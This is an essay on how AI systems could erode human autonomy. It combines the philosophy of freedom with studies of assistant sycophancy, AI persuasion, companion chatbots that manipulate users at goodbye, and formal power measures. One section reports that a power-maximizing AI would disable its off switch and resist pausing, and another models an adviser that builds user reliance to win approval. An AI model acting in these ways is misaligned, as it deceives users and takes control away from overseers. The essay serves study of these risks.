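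In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Berlin defined freedom as the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants. He later noticed that this definition lets people become free by wanting less. A slave who wants to travel is unfree because he cannot leave the estate. If his master rids him of that desire, nothing stops him from doing what he wants, so the definition implies that he is now free, even though he still cannot leave. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Berlin corrected this by making freedom depend on which options are open to a person, whether or not she wants to take them.

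An AI system built to give people what they want can succeed by changing their wants to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that systems aligned with human intentions would tend to do this.

Berlin's correction deals with the slave's case but helps little with Ana's. Her door is open, so she is free to go out, however frightened she is. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin accepts that a captive who wrongly believes he is locked in is free to leave, as Kramer does in the case of Kathy's unlocked shed. But Dworkin adds that captors who plant this belief take away some of the man's power to determine what he does. Ana has likewise lost some of her autonomy while remaining free. We could instead count obstacles inside the mind, as MacCallum does, and call her fear a restriction, but then we would need to explain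 why other people's ordinary fears are not restrictions too.

A definition of subjugation can start from the loss of autonomy:

> Another party subjugates a person by distorting her beliefs and desires when its influence on them keeps her from governing a large part of her life by her own beliefs and values.

If the definition left out "a large part", a single misleading advertisement would count as subjugating everyone it fooled. The phrase "of her own" is the hardest to interpret, because everyone gets most of their beliefs and many of their desires from others.

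### Sour grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox wants the grapes less because he can't have them, and he does not notice that this is the reason. Elster called this an adaptive preference. He distinguished it from deliberate efforts to change one's own desires, as when a Stoic trains himself not to want what he cannot control, and from learning, as when someone tries both city and country life and finds that she prefers the country.

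In the harsh version of the flat, Ana has spent fourteen months behind a door that opens only for approved trips. Suppose she now says that she never much liked going out. Elster's account suggests we could test whether this preference is adaptive by letting her go out freely and waiting. An adaptive preference should weaken once she has the option again, while one based on experience should last. The test can miss adaptation that has become habit, so we learn more if Ana starts going out again than if she doesn't.

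Adaptive preferences are one reason Sen and Nussbaum ask what people are able to do rather than how satisfied they are. People who have been poor or subordinate for a long time may report contentment because they have stopped hoping for anything else. But it would be condescending to assume this of everyone who accepts a bad situation. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that people who make the best of limited options often know exactly what they are giving up. Ana may still want to go out, and say she dislikes it just to avoid another argument with the system.

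If Ana's door is shut, she may form an adaptive preference and stop wanting to go out, even if nobody is trying to change what she wants. If a system instead persuades her to stay in, her desires change while the door is already open, so opening it can't test whether the system has restricted her.

### Is the wish to stay in Ana's own?

Suppose the door opens whenever Ana asks. Every morning for six months, the system reads her the local news, including every assault within five miles. The stories are all true, but the system leaves out that assaults are falling and that nobody has been attacked on her street for years. Ana stops going out in the evenings, then stops going out at all, and says she prefers staying in.

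Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) argues that people not only want to do things but also want some of their desires, and not others, to move them. One addict takes a drug but wishes that his craving did not control him, and another is glad to have the craving. For Frankfurt, only the second addict acts on a desire that he has made his own.

Ana resembles the willing addict. She says she wants her fear to keep her at home, because she thinks it protects her. She would fail the test if she thought the fear was silly but could not overcome it. The test therefore detects inner conflict, which successful persuasion removes. Frankfurt accepted this result because he held that if a person identifies with what moves her to act, it does not matter how she came to do so.

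Dworkin thought it did matter. He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He also required that others not influence a person in ways that subvert this reflection, for example by hypnosis, manipulation or subliminal suggestion. He called this condition procedural independence. Education also influences how people reflect, but it usually makes them better at it.

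It is hard to say whether the news reports subvert Ana's reflection, because she reasons as well as she ever did, but from a skewed sample. Whether she lacks procedural independence depends on whether skewing the sample counts as manipulation.

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) instead defines autonomy by how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not result from something that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

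To apply Christman's test, someone other than the system could show Ana the stories it read to her and those it left out, and ask whether she would have objected to the selection at the time. If she says she would have switched the system off, her wish to stay in is not her own by that test. Her answer isn't conclusive, since six months of fear may have made her grateful for any warning.

The test can also be too strict. A girl whose parents force her to practise the piano may resist for years and then become a pianist who loves music. That love seems to be her own, even though she resisted the way it developed. Christman later gave more weight to whether a person would feel alienated from a desire now if she reflected on its history. The pianist would not feel alienated in this way, but Ana might.

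| Why Ana stays in | Frankfurt | Dworkin | Christman (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gives her a fair account of a real danger | Her own wish | Her own wish | Her own wish |
| It reads her only the frightening stories, all true | Her own wish | Depends on whether this is manipulation | Not her own if she would have objected |
| It invents attacks | Her own wish | Not her own | Not her own if she would have objected |
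| She knows her fear is excessive but cannot overcome it | Not her own | Depends on whether she can still reflect on it and try to change it | Depends on how the fear developed |

Ana is assumed to endorse her fear in every row of the table except the last. Frankfurt's test cannot distinguish a fair warning from an invented attack, so it is a poor basis for defining subjugation. Christman's test is more useful for judging AI systems because their logs can record how an influence worked, which would be hard to reconstruct when one person influences another.

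### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and deference

A system *persuades* Ana when it gives her reasons she can weigh, for example by showing her a police notice about robberies near the station. It *deceives* her when it leads her to believe something that its own records contradict. If the false belief is about what she can do or what will happen if she does it, the deception is also interference, because it misrepresents her options.

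*Manipulation* is harder to define. On a common account, a manipulator exploits a weakness in someone's judgement and need not say anything false. The system would manipulate Ana if it waited until she was tired and upset before asking whether she really wanted to go to her evening class. The news reports work in a similar way, because people tend to judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall examples, so a stream of true stories about assaults makes assaults seem common. A guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it, which counts against some philosophers' view that manipulation must be hidden.

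Ana *defers* to the system if she asks it to choose her route home and decides to follow its choice. She can defer and still govern herself if she has accurate information about how well it chooses and can go back to choosing for herself. Philosophers disagree about how much control a person can hand over and remain autonomous. Marina Oshana argues that someone who hands control of her life to others is not autonomous, however willingly she did it. Such a person may still be autonomous by Dworkin's and Christman's tests. A system could also manipulate Ana into deferring, so her saying "I chose this" doesn't prove that she governs herself.

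### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of these effects in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Under the study's definition, a conversation causes situational disempowerment if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values.

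The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might tell her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her to rank jobs above wildlife, against her own view. Or she might ask it to write a public comment for her, and it might write one that doesn't express what she thinks.

Transcripts seldom reveal a person's deeper values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each axis. When it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

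| Axis | Example of severe potential | Rate of severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

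Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe potential to distort beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The assistant rarely invented a false belief outright. More often, users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the assistant agreed emphatically, and the users built on its agreement. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most showed no regret. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me", which is the alienation Christman's later account describes. The users who kept their false beliefs are more like Ana, whose contentment is weak evidence of whether she governs herself.

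A person who starts with a delusion is partly its source, so the assistant did not simply impose it. But she may mistake the assistant's agreement for an independent opinion. If she would have stopped asking the assistant once she learned how readily it agreed with people in her position, the assistant's contribution to her belief fails Christman's test.

According to the paper, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation still sees the world accurately and acts on her values. She would be disempowered if she lost a skill she needed to do these things, such as the ability to recognise what matters to her. Children defer to their parents, and some adults enter relationships in which they give up authority. The paper also counts this deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, values taken from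 someone else, or actions that conflict with their own values.

This follows from the definition, but other definitions may give different answers. A navigator who has forgotten how to steer by the stars depends on whoever runs the satellites. That would trouble a republican if the operators could cut her off at will. If Ana loses her ability to plan, she may fall below the threshold for practical reason, even though every plan the system makes for her suits her values.

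To study changes over time, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before that, but the rise continued for months. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users may report simple errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

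Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, on all three axes, and to conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. They approved less often than average where there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions, partly because regret was itself one of the signs. A company that trained an assistant to maximise approval could therefore reward it for misleading people who never find out. But when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.

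The figures measure the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm, and a doctor has that potential over every patient. The study rated each transcript separately, so it could not follow a user who regretted a decision the next day and told a friend. It probably missed real cases for this reason, but its ratings may also include false positives. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, which is more reassuring for common categories than for rare ones. If the rater wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the highest rate of severe potential the study found.

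Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when the paper came out, and the team used Anthropic's models to rate the company's own product, Claude. The Anthropic connection gave them access to conversations that outsiders cannot see. They published their rating instructions so others can repeat the study on other assistants, which would show whether the pattern is specific to Claude. For now, the study gives good evidence that assistants influence people's beliefs and personal decisions, and some evidence that a small number of people lost autonomy. It does not show that Claude subjugates anyone, because a single conversation cannot show that an assistant governs a large part of someone's life.

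### Out-arguing champion debaters

Experiments can show what people would have believed without a conversation, which transcripts can't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

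Compared with the unrelated chat, AI persuaders moved people's ratings by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. The debaters had a smaller effect than the AI even though they included four world champions, chose the topics, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, they did not improve significantly.

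The AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when the researchers made it write at a debater's speed and length. Its normal replies took under a second and averaged 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. These limits cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

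In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy views, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation. They do not know whether repeated conversations would make the changes last, and a system that talks to Ana every morning could repeat its arguments many times.

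These experiments show influence but don't establish manipulation, because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade by giving information, which people ought to weigh. Still, a listener who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can hardly check them all. If the number of claims persuades her because she has no time to evaluate them, her reflection lacks the independence that Dworkin required. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether extra claims persuade by adding good reasons or by making a case look strong. The experiments also didn't measure lost autonomy, since a participant who changes her mind about one policy may simply have learned something.

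### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Manipulation is easier to recognise when someone has already decided what to do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user in a short conversation with each chatbot, and the researchers then sent a farewell.

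Two of the authors judged which replies were manipulative. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, and the share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. In these replies, the chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to need them, hinted at something they would miss, pressed them with questions, ignored their goodbye, or described holding them back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The companies that run the other apps profit from longer use, but the audit cannot show whether they designed these replies or their models learned them from human writing.

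In a follow-up experiment on five of the tactics, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got an ordinary goodbye in reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot teased them by saying it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. When it wrote that it grabbed them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the teasing message, and anger led people to write more in reply to all five tactics. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the teasing message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

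This is good evidence of manipulation, though the tactics differ. A chatbot that pleads that it exists only for the user exploits her politeness and gives her no reason to stay. The promise of one more thing might be a fair offer if the chatbot had something worth saying. De Freitas and colleagues showed the messages to 1,137 other people, who rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But the teasing message, which had kept people longest, did not make them significantly more inclined to quit the app or complain about it, so users may not object to the tactic that works best on them.

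The experiments show little loss of autonomy. A button for ending the conversation stayed on the screen, so the chatbot didn't take away any options. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that she wanted to leave. For a minute or so, these people resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because they acted on politeness or irritation that they would rather have ignored. A companion chatbot would come closer to subjugating someone if it kept her talking like this every night until she gave up seeing her friends, but no experiment lasted longer than one conversation.

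### Testing the assistants themselves

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how AI assistants respond to requests that bear on a user's agency. They used one model, GPT-4.1, to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and another, o3, to mark the assistants' replies against a list of faults. The latest version covers 25 models, and these are their average scores:

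| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false statement in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help without being given the answer | 33.5% |
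| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the assistant needs | 24.2% |

Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while many older models almost never asked. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models were the best at leaving important decisions to users and the worst at respecting their unusual values. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the assistants people use in late 2026.

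To check the marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. o3's marks agreed moderately well with the average human mark, and better than individual people agreed with one another. This suggests that o3 applied the criteria consistently, but the disagreement among people also shows that there is little consensus on what supports agency.

The benchmark does not show that an assistant influenced anyone or reduced their autonomy, because no real users took part. The test closest to manipulation gives the user unusual values and marks an assistant down for steering her towards money. But telling her what she would give up for her love of palindromes could be ordinary persuasion. Sturgeon and colleagues present the scores as a diagnostic tool and advise developers not to treat them as a target.

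The benchmark also treats deference more strictly than *Who's in Charge?* does. Suppose Ana tells an assistant that she is exhausted, asks it to decide whether she should leave her job, and says she will do whatever it recommends. The benchmark gives the assistant a low score if it chooses for her, on the ground that she would no longer be the real source of her action. Under the definition of situational disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?*, the choice harms her only if it rests on false beliefs or does not fit her values. The benchmark's rule is safer for a single exchange with a stranger, whose values the assistant has had little chance to learn. It is less convincing for an assistant that has known Ana for years and whose advice she has often rejected.

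## Measuring how much a person can still do

An investigator could use a measure of agency to score what Ana can do before and after a system is introduced, and treat the difference as her loss. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several such measures, but each leaves out something that at least one definition of subjugation depends on.

### Counting options

The simplest method is to count options. In "On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice" (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu compared menus, which are sets of options from which a person takes one. They asked when one menu offers more freedom of choice than another, and made three assumptions:

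1. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
2. A menu with two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

The only ranking that satisfies all three assumptions is by number of options. The library alone ties with the cinema alone, and they still tie if we add the park to both. The park alone ties with the station alone, and they still tie if we add the cinema to both. So a choice between the park and the library ties with a choice between the station and the cinema, because both tie with a choice between the park and the cinema. Similar steps show that any two menus of equal size tie, and the second assumption ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

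Pattanaik and Xu were uneasy about their result. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car, so neither has a choice. If we then offer both of them a red car, the third assumption implies that they still have equal freedom, even though the first can choose between a train and a car and the second can choose only the colour of the car.

Amartya Sen objected to the first assumption. Under that assumption, someone who can only walk home and someone who can only hop home on one leg are equally free. It also helps lead to the conclusion that three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. If Ana's system barred her from the hospital, the library and her sister's street but gave her access to four car parks, her count of options would rise by one.

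The number of options a person has can rise even as they lose the ones they care about most. A defender of counting can consistently reply that the quality of options is separate from the amount of choice, but the count would still miss those losses. A list of capabilities avoids this problem by naming the options that matter, though people will disagree about what belongs on the list.

### Empowerment

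In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which depends on how far a person's actions determine what happens next. For a single step it is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a} p(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a) \, \log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid a)}{\sum_{b} p(b)\, P(s' \mid b)}$$

Here $a$ is an action the person could take and $s'$ is a state of the world that could follow. $P(s' \mid a)$ is the probability of that state if she takes that action, and $p(a)$ is the probability that she takes it. $b$ runs over all her actions, so the denominator is the overall probability of $s'$. The fraction is greater than 1 when an action makes a state more likely than it is overall. The logarithm turns this into bits, where one bit is a choice between two outcomes she can bring about with certainty. $\max$ means that we use the pattern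 of choices $p(a)$ that gives the largest total.

Engineers call this quantity channel capacity and use it to calculate how much information a telephone line can carry. In Ana's case, the channel runs from her requests to where she ends up. Her empowerment is the most that someone could learn about her requests by seeing only where she ended up.

Suppose Ana can reliably reach eight destinations, and set aside the option of staying at home. The best pattern is to ask for each destination one time in eight. Each request makes its destination certain, so the fraction is $1 \div \tfrac{1}{8} = 8$, and her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The figure changes as follows when the system behaves differently:

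| What the system does | Ana's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Takes her wherever she asks | 3 bits |
| Blocks four of the eight destinations | 2 bits |
| Could block four of them but never does | 3 bits |
| Keeps her at home on 1 trip in 1,000, whatever she asks | 2.997 bits |
| Picks one of the eight at random, whatever she asks | 0 bits |

The last row shows an advantage of empowerment over counting. Ana could still end up in any of eight places, but she has no say in which, so every fraction equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and her empowerment is zero. Empowerment also ignores duplicate actions, so a second button that opens the same door adds nothing. But it does count duplicate outcomes, so the north and south entrances of a supermarket are two states unless whoever builds the model merges them.

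The third row is a problem for anyone who defines subjugation in terms of domination. $P(s' \mid a)$ describes what would happen if Ana made a request. The system would grant the request, so its power to refuse doesn't change this probability. Empowerment depends only on the overall chance of interference, so it fits Carter and Kramer's view of freedom and not Pettit's.

### Buttons without labels

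Another objection is that empowerment does not account for what a person knows. Imagine a remote control that can do anything in the universe, with no labels on its buttons. Its owner has enormous empowerment, because each button reliably brings about a different state, but she cannot use the remote to get anything she wants. The formula uses the best pattern of button presses, whether or not she knows what the buttons do. She could learn by pressing them one at a time if every effect were reversible, but some of the buttons would destroy the planet.

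Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a measure that depends on what people can knowingly achieve. They want AI systems to increase human power directly, without guessing which goals people currently have. For a person $h$ in a situation $s$, they define

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s, g)^{\zeta}$$

A goal $g$ is any set of outcomes the person might want, such as being at the hospital. $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that she would achieve it, given what she knows, the mistakes she makes, and what the AI system and other people would do. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, so a goal she can achieve only some of the time adds less than its probability to the sum. With $\zeta = 2$, two goals that she can achieve for certain contribute 2, while four goals that each have a 50% chance contribute 1. If she can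 achieve $k$ different goals for certain, her power is $\log_2 k$, so Ana's eight destinations again give 3 bits.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can do either of two tasks, and a person has two buttons. Suppose the tasks are to send Ana a taxi to the hospital or a taxi to her sister's. If the system commits to what each button does and Ana never presses the wrong one, she can achieve either goal and has 1 bit of power. If it sends a taxi to the hospital without asking, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so she has 0 bits. If it gives her unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, each goal has a probability of one half, and with $\zeta = 2$ her power is $\log_2(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}) = -1$ bit. The result is negative because $\zeta = 2$ penalizes unreliability. Without that penalty ($\zeta = 1$), unlabelled buttons would give her 0 bits, the same as having no choice,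 which also seems reasonable.

Mistakes matter for long menus too. Heitzig and Potham assume that people usually pick the option that suits their goal, but that each extra option is one more they could pick by accident. Suppose the right option is always about 20 times as likely to be picked as any particular wrong one. With $\zeta = 2$, Ana's power then peaks at 2.4 bits, with a menu of about 19 options. With 1,000 options, her power would be −1.4 bits, although her empowerment would be almost 10. So on this measure a new option can make a person less powerful, which contradicts Pattanaik and Xu's second assumption. The difficulty of finding one switch in a long settings menu may be a reason to doubt that assumption.

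Heitzig and Potham also tried the measure in a small simulation, in which a locked door on a grid kept a person from the square she wanted to reach. They rewarded the AI system only for her power and did not tell it her goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This is evidence that the measure can guide a system, but a simulation with one person and a few squares provides hardly any evidence of what a capable system would do with the measure.

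A system's unused power to block a person can lower her measured power, because the 2025 model predicts her behaviour by assuming that she expects the worst from any action the system has not ruled out by a binding commitment. Suppose Ana's system could block all eight trips and has committed itself to nothing. Leaving habit aside, the Ana in the model expects every request to fail, so she names a destination at random and has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching the one she wants. With $\zeta = 2$, her power is $\log_2(8 \times \tfrac{1}{64}) = -3$ bits. Heitzig and Potham adopt this assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, and do not claim that it is realistic. The Ana who has used her door for three years without trouble asks for the place she wants and gets there, so a model of her actual behaviour would give her 3 bits.

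The measure therefore detects domination only when being dominated makes a person more cautious, so someone who did not know about the system's power would lose no bits.

### Fairness between people

Power has to be compared across people if one person's loss may pay for another's gain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive their measure more carefully from axioms and say more about how to combine individual scores. If $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits, the power of the group is

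$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, which lowers the group's score, while a person with a lot of power adds almost nothing. The parameter $\xi$ (xi) sets how heavily the score is weighted towards the least powerful.

Suppose Ana and her neighbour Ben each have 1 bit and $\xi = 1$, the value that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025. The sum is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. If the system takes away Ana's last choice, her term alone becomes 1, so nothing it gives Ben can make up for her loss. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to $k$ other people with 1 bit each can outweigh such a loss if $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$.

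With $\xi = 1$, that protection holds only against gains to one other person. Add a second neighbour, Carla, who also has 1 bit, and the sum starts at 1.5. If the system takes Ana's last choice and raises Ben and Carla from two options to eight each (3 bits), the sum falls to $1 + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} = 1.25$ and the group's score goes up. To protect Ana against gains to a million neighbours, $\xi$ would have to be about 20, and the score would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people. Anyone who uses such a total to judge a claim of subjugation should publish the individual scores beside it.

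Near-duplicates are a problem here too. Heitzig and Potham concede that some goals come in many more variations than others. If a model contains 50 goals about which soup Ana buys and one about voting, and she can achieve all 51, losing the vote lowers her score by 0.03 bits. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But the score then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, and they list this choice among the things that could go wrong.

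An AI system that tried to increase this measure might also do things its users would not welcome. Heitzig and Potham list several:

- It might gain more power than it gives, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand.
- It might give people false beliefs about one another, where true beliefs would make them worse at achieving their goals.
- It might shift power between people, or between the present and the future.
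- It would usually prevent people from destroying it, and would sometimes refuse to let them pause it.

In their numerical example of the last one, a person has 100 bits while the system is running and 90 while it is paused. The system disables the button that would let her destroy it unless she is very unlikely to press that button. It keeps the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at any step is below about 1 in 11.

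Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula defines it. A republican theorist would say they are, because a system that can disable its own off switch has a power that people do not control, and so dominates them even if it gives them more options than they have ever had. The formula does not capture this domination because it measures power-to, not power-over. One of the paper's appendices suggests partly remedying this by making the system plan as if it had a small chance of failing or becoming corrupted, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

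### An adviser that can only talk

Ana's system might have no control over the door and do nothing except give advice. She can ignore it, so a measure based on blocked options finds no loss. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how she could lose power anyway. The central quantity is $\varepsilon_t$ (epsilon), the share of her behaviour at time $t$ that follows the advice. With probability $\varepsilon_t$ she does what the system recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done on her own. The system's messages change this share:

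$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)$$

The message at time $t$ is $m_t$, and $\eta(m_t)$ (eta) is how much it encourages reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high $\eta$. The factor $1 - \varepsilon_t$ is the part of Ana's behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, and $\delta$ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades. If every message has an $\eta$ of 0.1 and reliance does not fade, her $\varepsilon_t$ rises from 0 to 0.10 after one message, 0.19 after two, and about 0.65 after ten.

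Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

1. It must not depend on assumptions about how likely people are to have various goals.
2. It must measure how far someone can steer events, not how lucky her situation is.
3. It must give the adviser zero power when its messages have no effect, and as much power as a system acting directly when the person always complies.
4. It must allow a subtraction, so that we can state how much less a person attains than she could have attained at the start.

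Empowerment fails the fourth condition because it does not account for what the person values. A loss of one bit could mean that she can no longer see her sister or that she can no longer visit a car park.

Oberman's own measure of a person's power is what she can guarantee:

$$W_u(x, \varepsilon) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x, \varepsilon)$$

Here $x$ is Ana's situation, and $u$ scores outcomes by how much she values them. $\pi$ is her plan for the occasions when she does not follow the advice, and $\sigma$ is the adviser's plan for what to say. $V$ is the total value she can expect, with later value counting for less. The formula gives the highest value she can guarantee herself if the adviser chooses the plan that is worst for her. Oberman takes the idea from Pettit, and measures her power against what the adviser could do, even if it never does it. As long as the adviser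 can recommend anything Ana could do by herself, a higher $\varepsilon$ never raises this guarantee, whatever she values.

The loss is a separate number:

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V_{u_0}^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_t^{\text{beh}}\right]$$

The first term is what Ana could have attained from her starting situation $x_0$ without an adviser, judged by her original values $u_0$. The second is what she can expect to attain from time $t$ on with her actual adviser.

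Suppose Ana values an evening class at 1 and an evening at home at 0, and left to herself would always go to class. Her reliance on the adviser has reached 0.19. If it always tells her to stay in, she goes to 81% of her classes, and both her guarantee and her expected result are 0.81 per evening. If it always tells her to go, she attends every class. Her guarantee is still 0.81, because the adviser could change its advice tomorrow, but $\mathrm{Dis}_t$ is zero. In Oberman's accounting, the loss is the damage already done to her situation, plus the reduction in what she can guarantee, minus a credit for an adviser that helps. When the adviser always tells her to go, the credit cancels the reduction.

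The same model yields one number that reflects unused power and another that doesn't. An assistant can therefore cause no net loss and still be open to the republican charge, while a lower guarantee doesn't show that anyone has been harmed.

Oberman's main results concern an adviser that earns approval from its user. Messages that build reliance please the user slightly less now, but a user who relies on the adviser approves more readily later. The adviser therefore gains from building reliance only if it gives enough weight to future approval. In one example, an adviser that values the next round at 45% of the present one always gives the most helpful answer, while one that values it at 55% spends two rounds building reliance first. In another, the best policy for earning approval never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

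A single test before release may correctly find that users hardly follow an adviser, but the adviser's own messages can later make them follow it more. An outside cap on $\varepsilon$ would limit how far Ana's guarantee can fall, and resetting the adviser's influence often enough would remove its incentive to make users rely on it. Neither measure would undo what has already happened, for example if Ana has given up her telephone on the adviser's advice.

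These results are mathematical, and no experiment has yet shown that real reliance follows the equation. A single number for reliance is also crude, because Ana may trust the system about trains and ignore it about her brother. The model omits people who learn from advice without obeying it, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a different road. It also always compares Ana with the person she was at the start, although her ability to manage alone may decline with disuse.

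### Heavy use and altered desires

Statistics about how much people use AI do not measure $\varepsilon$. If every programmer had an AI system write all their code, that alone would not show that programmers had lost power, because the system might be doing useful work under their direction. Usage figures would also be the same for two drivers who follow a navigation system every day, even if one still checks the map and overrules the system when it is wrong, while the other could no longer find the way alone. It would be more informative to find out whether people approve an AI system's decisions without reading them, what happens when they reject one, and what they can still do when the system is off. Interviews would help with some of this.

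None of the measures detects a change in what a person wants. Most of them ignore her actual desires by design, so that, as in Berlin's corrected definition, she doesn't count as freer just because she wants less. As a result, a system could talk Ana out of ever wanting to see her friends, and her score would stay the same as long as she could still reach them. Oberman's loss uses her original values, but the model assumes that she keeps acting on them and leaves changes of desire to later work. Detecting such a change requires evidence of how the desire arose, like the evidence *Who's in Charge?* looked for in transcripts.

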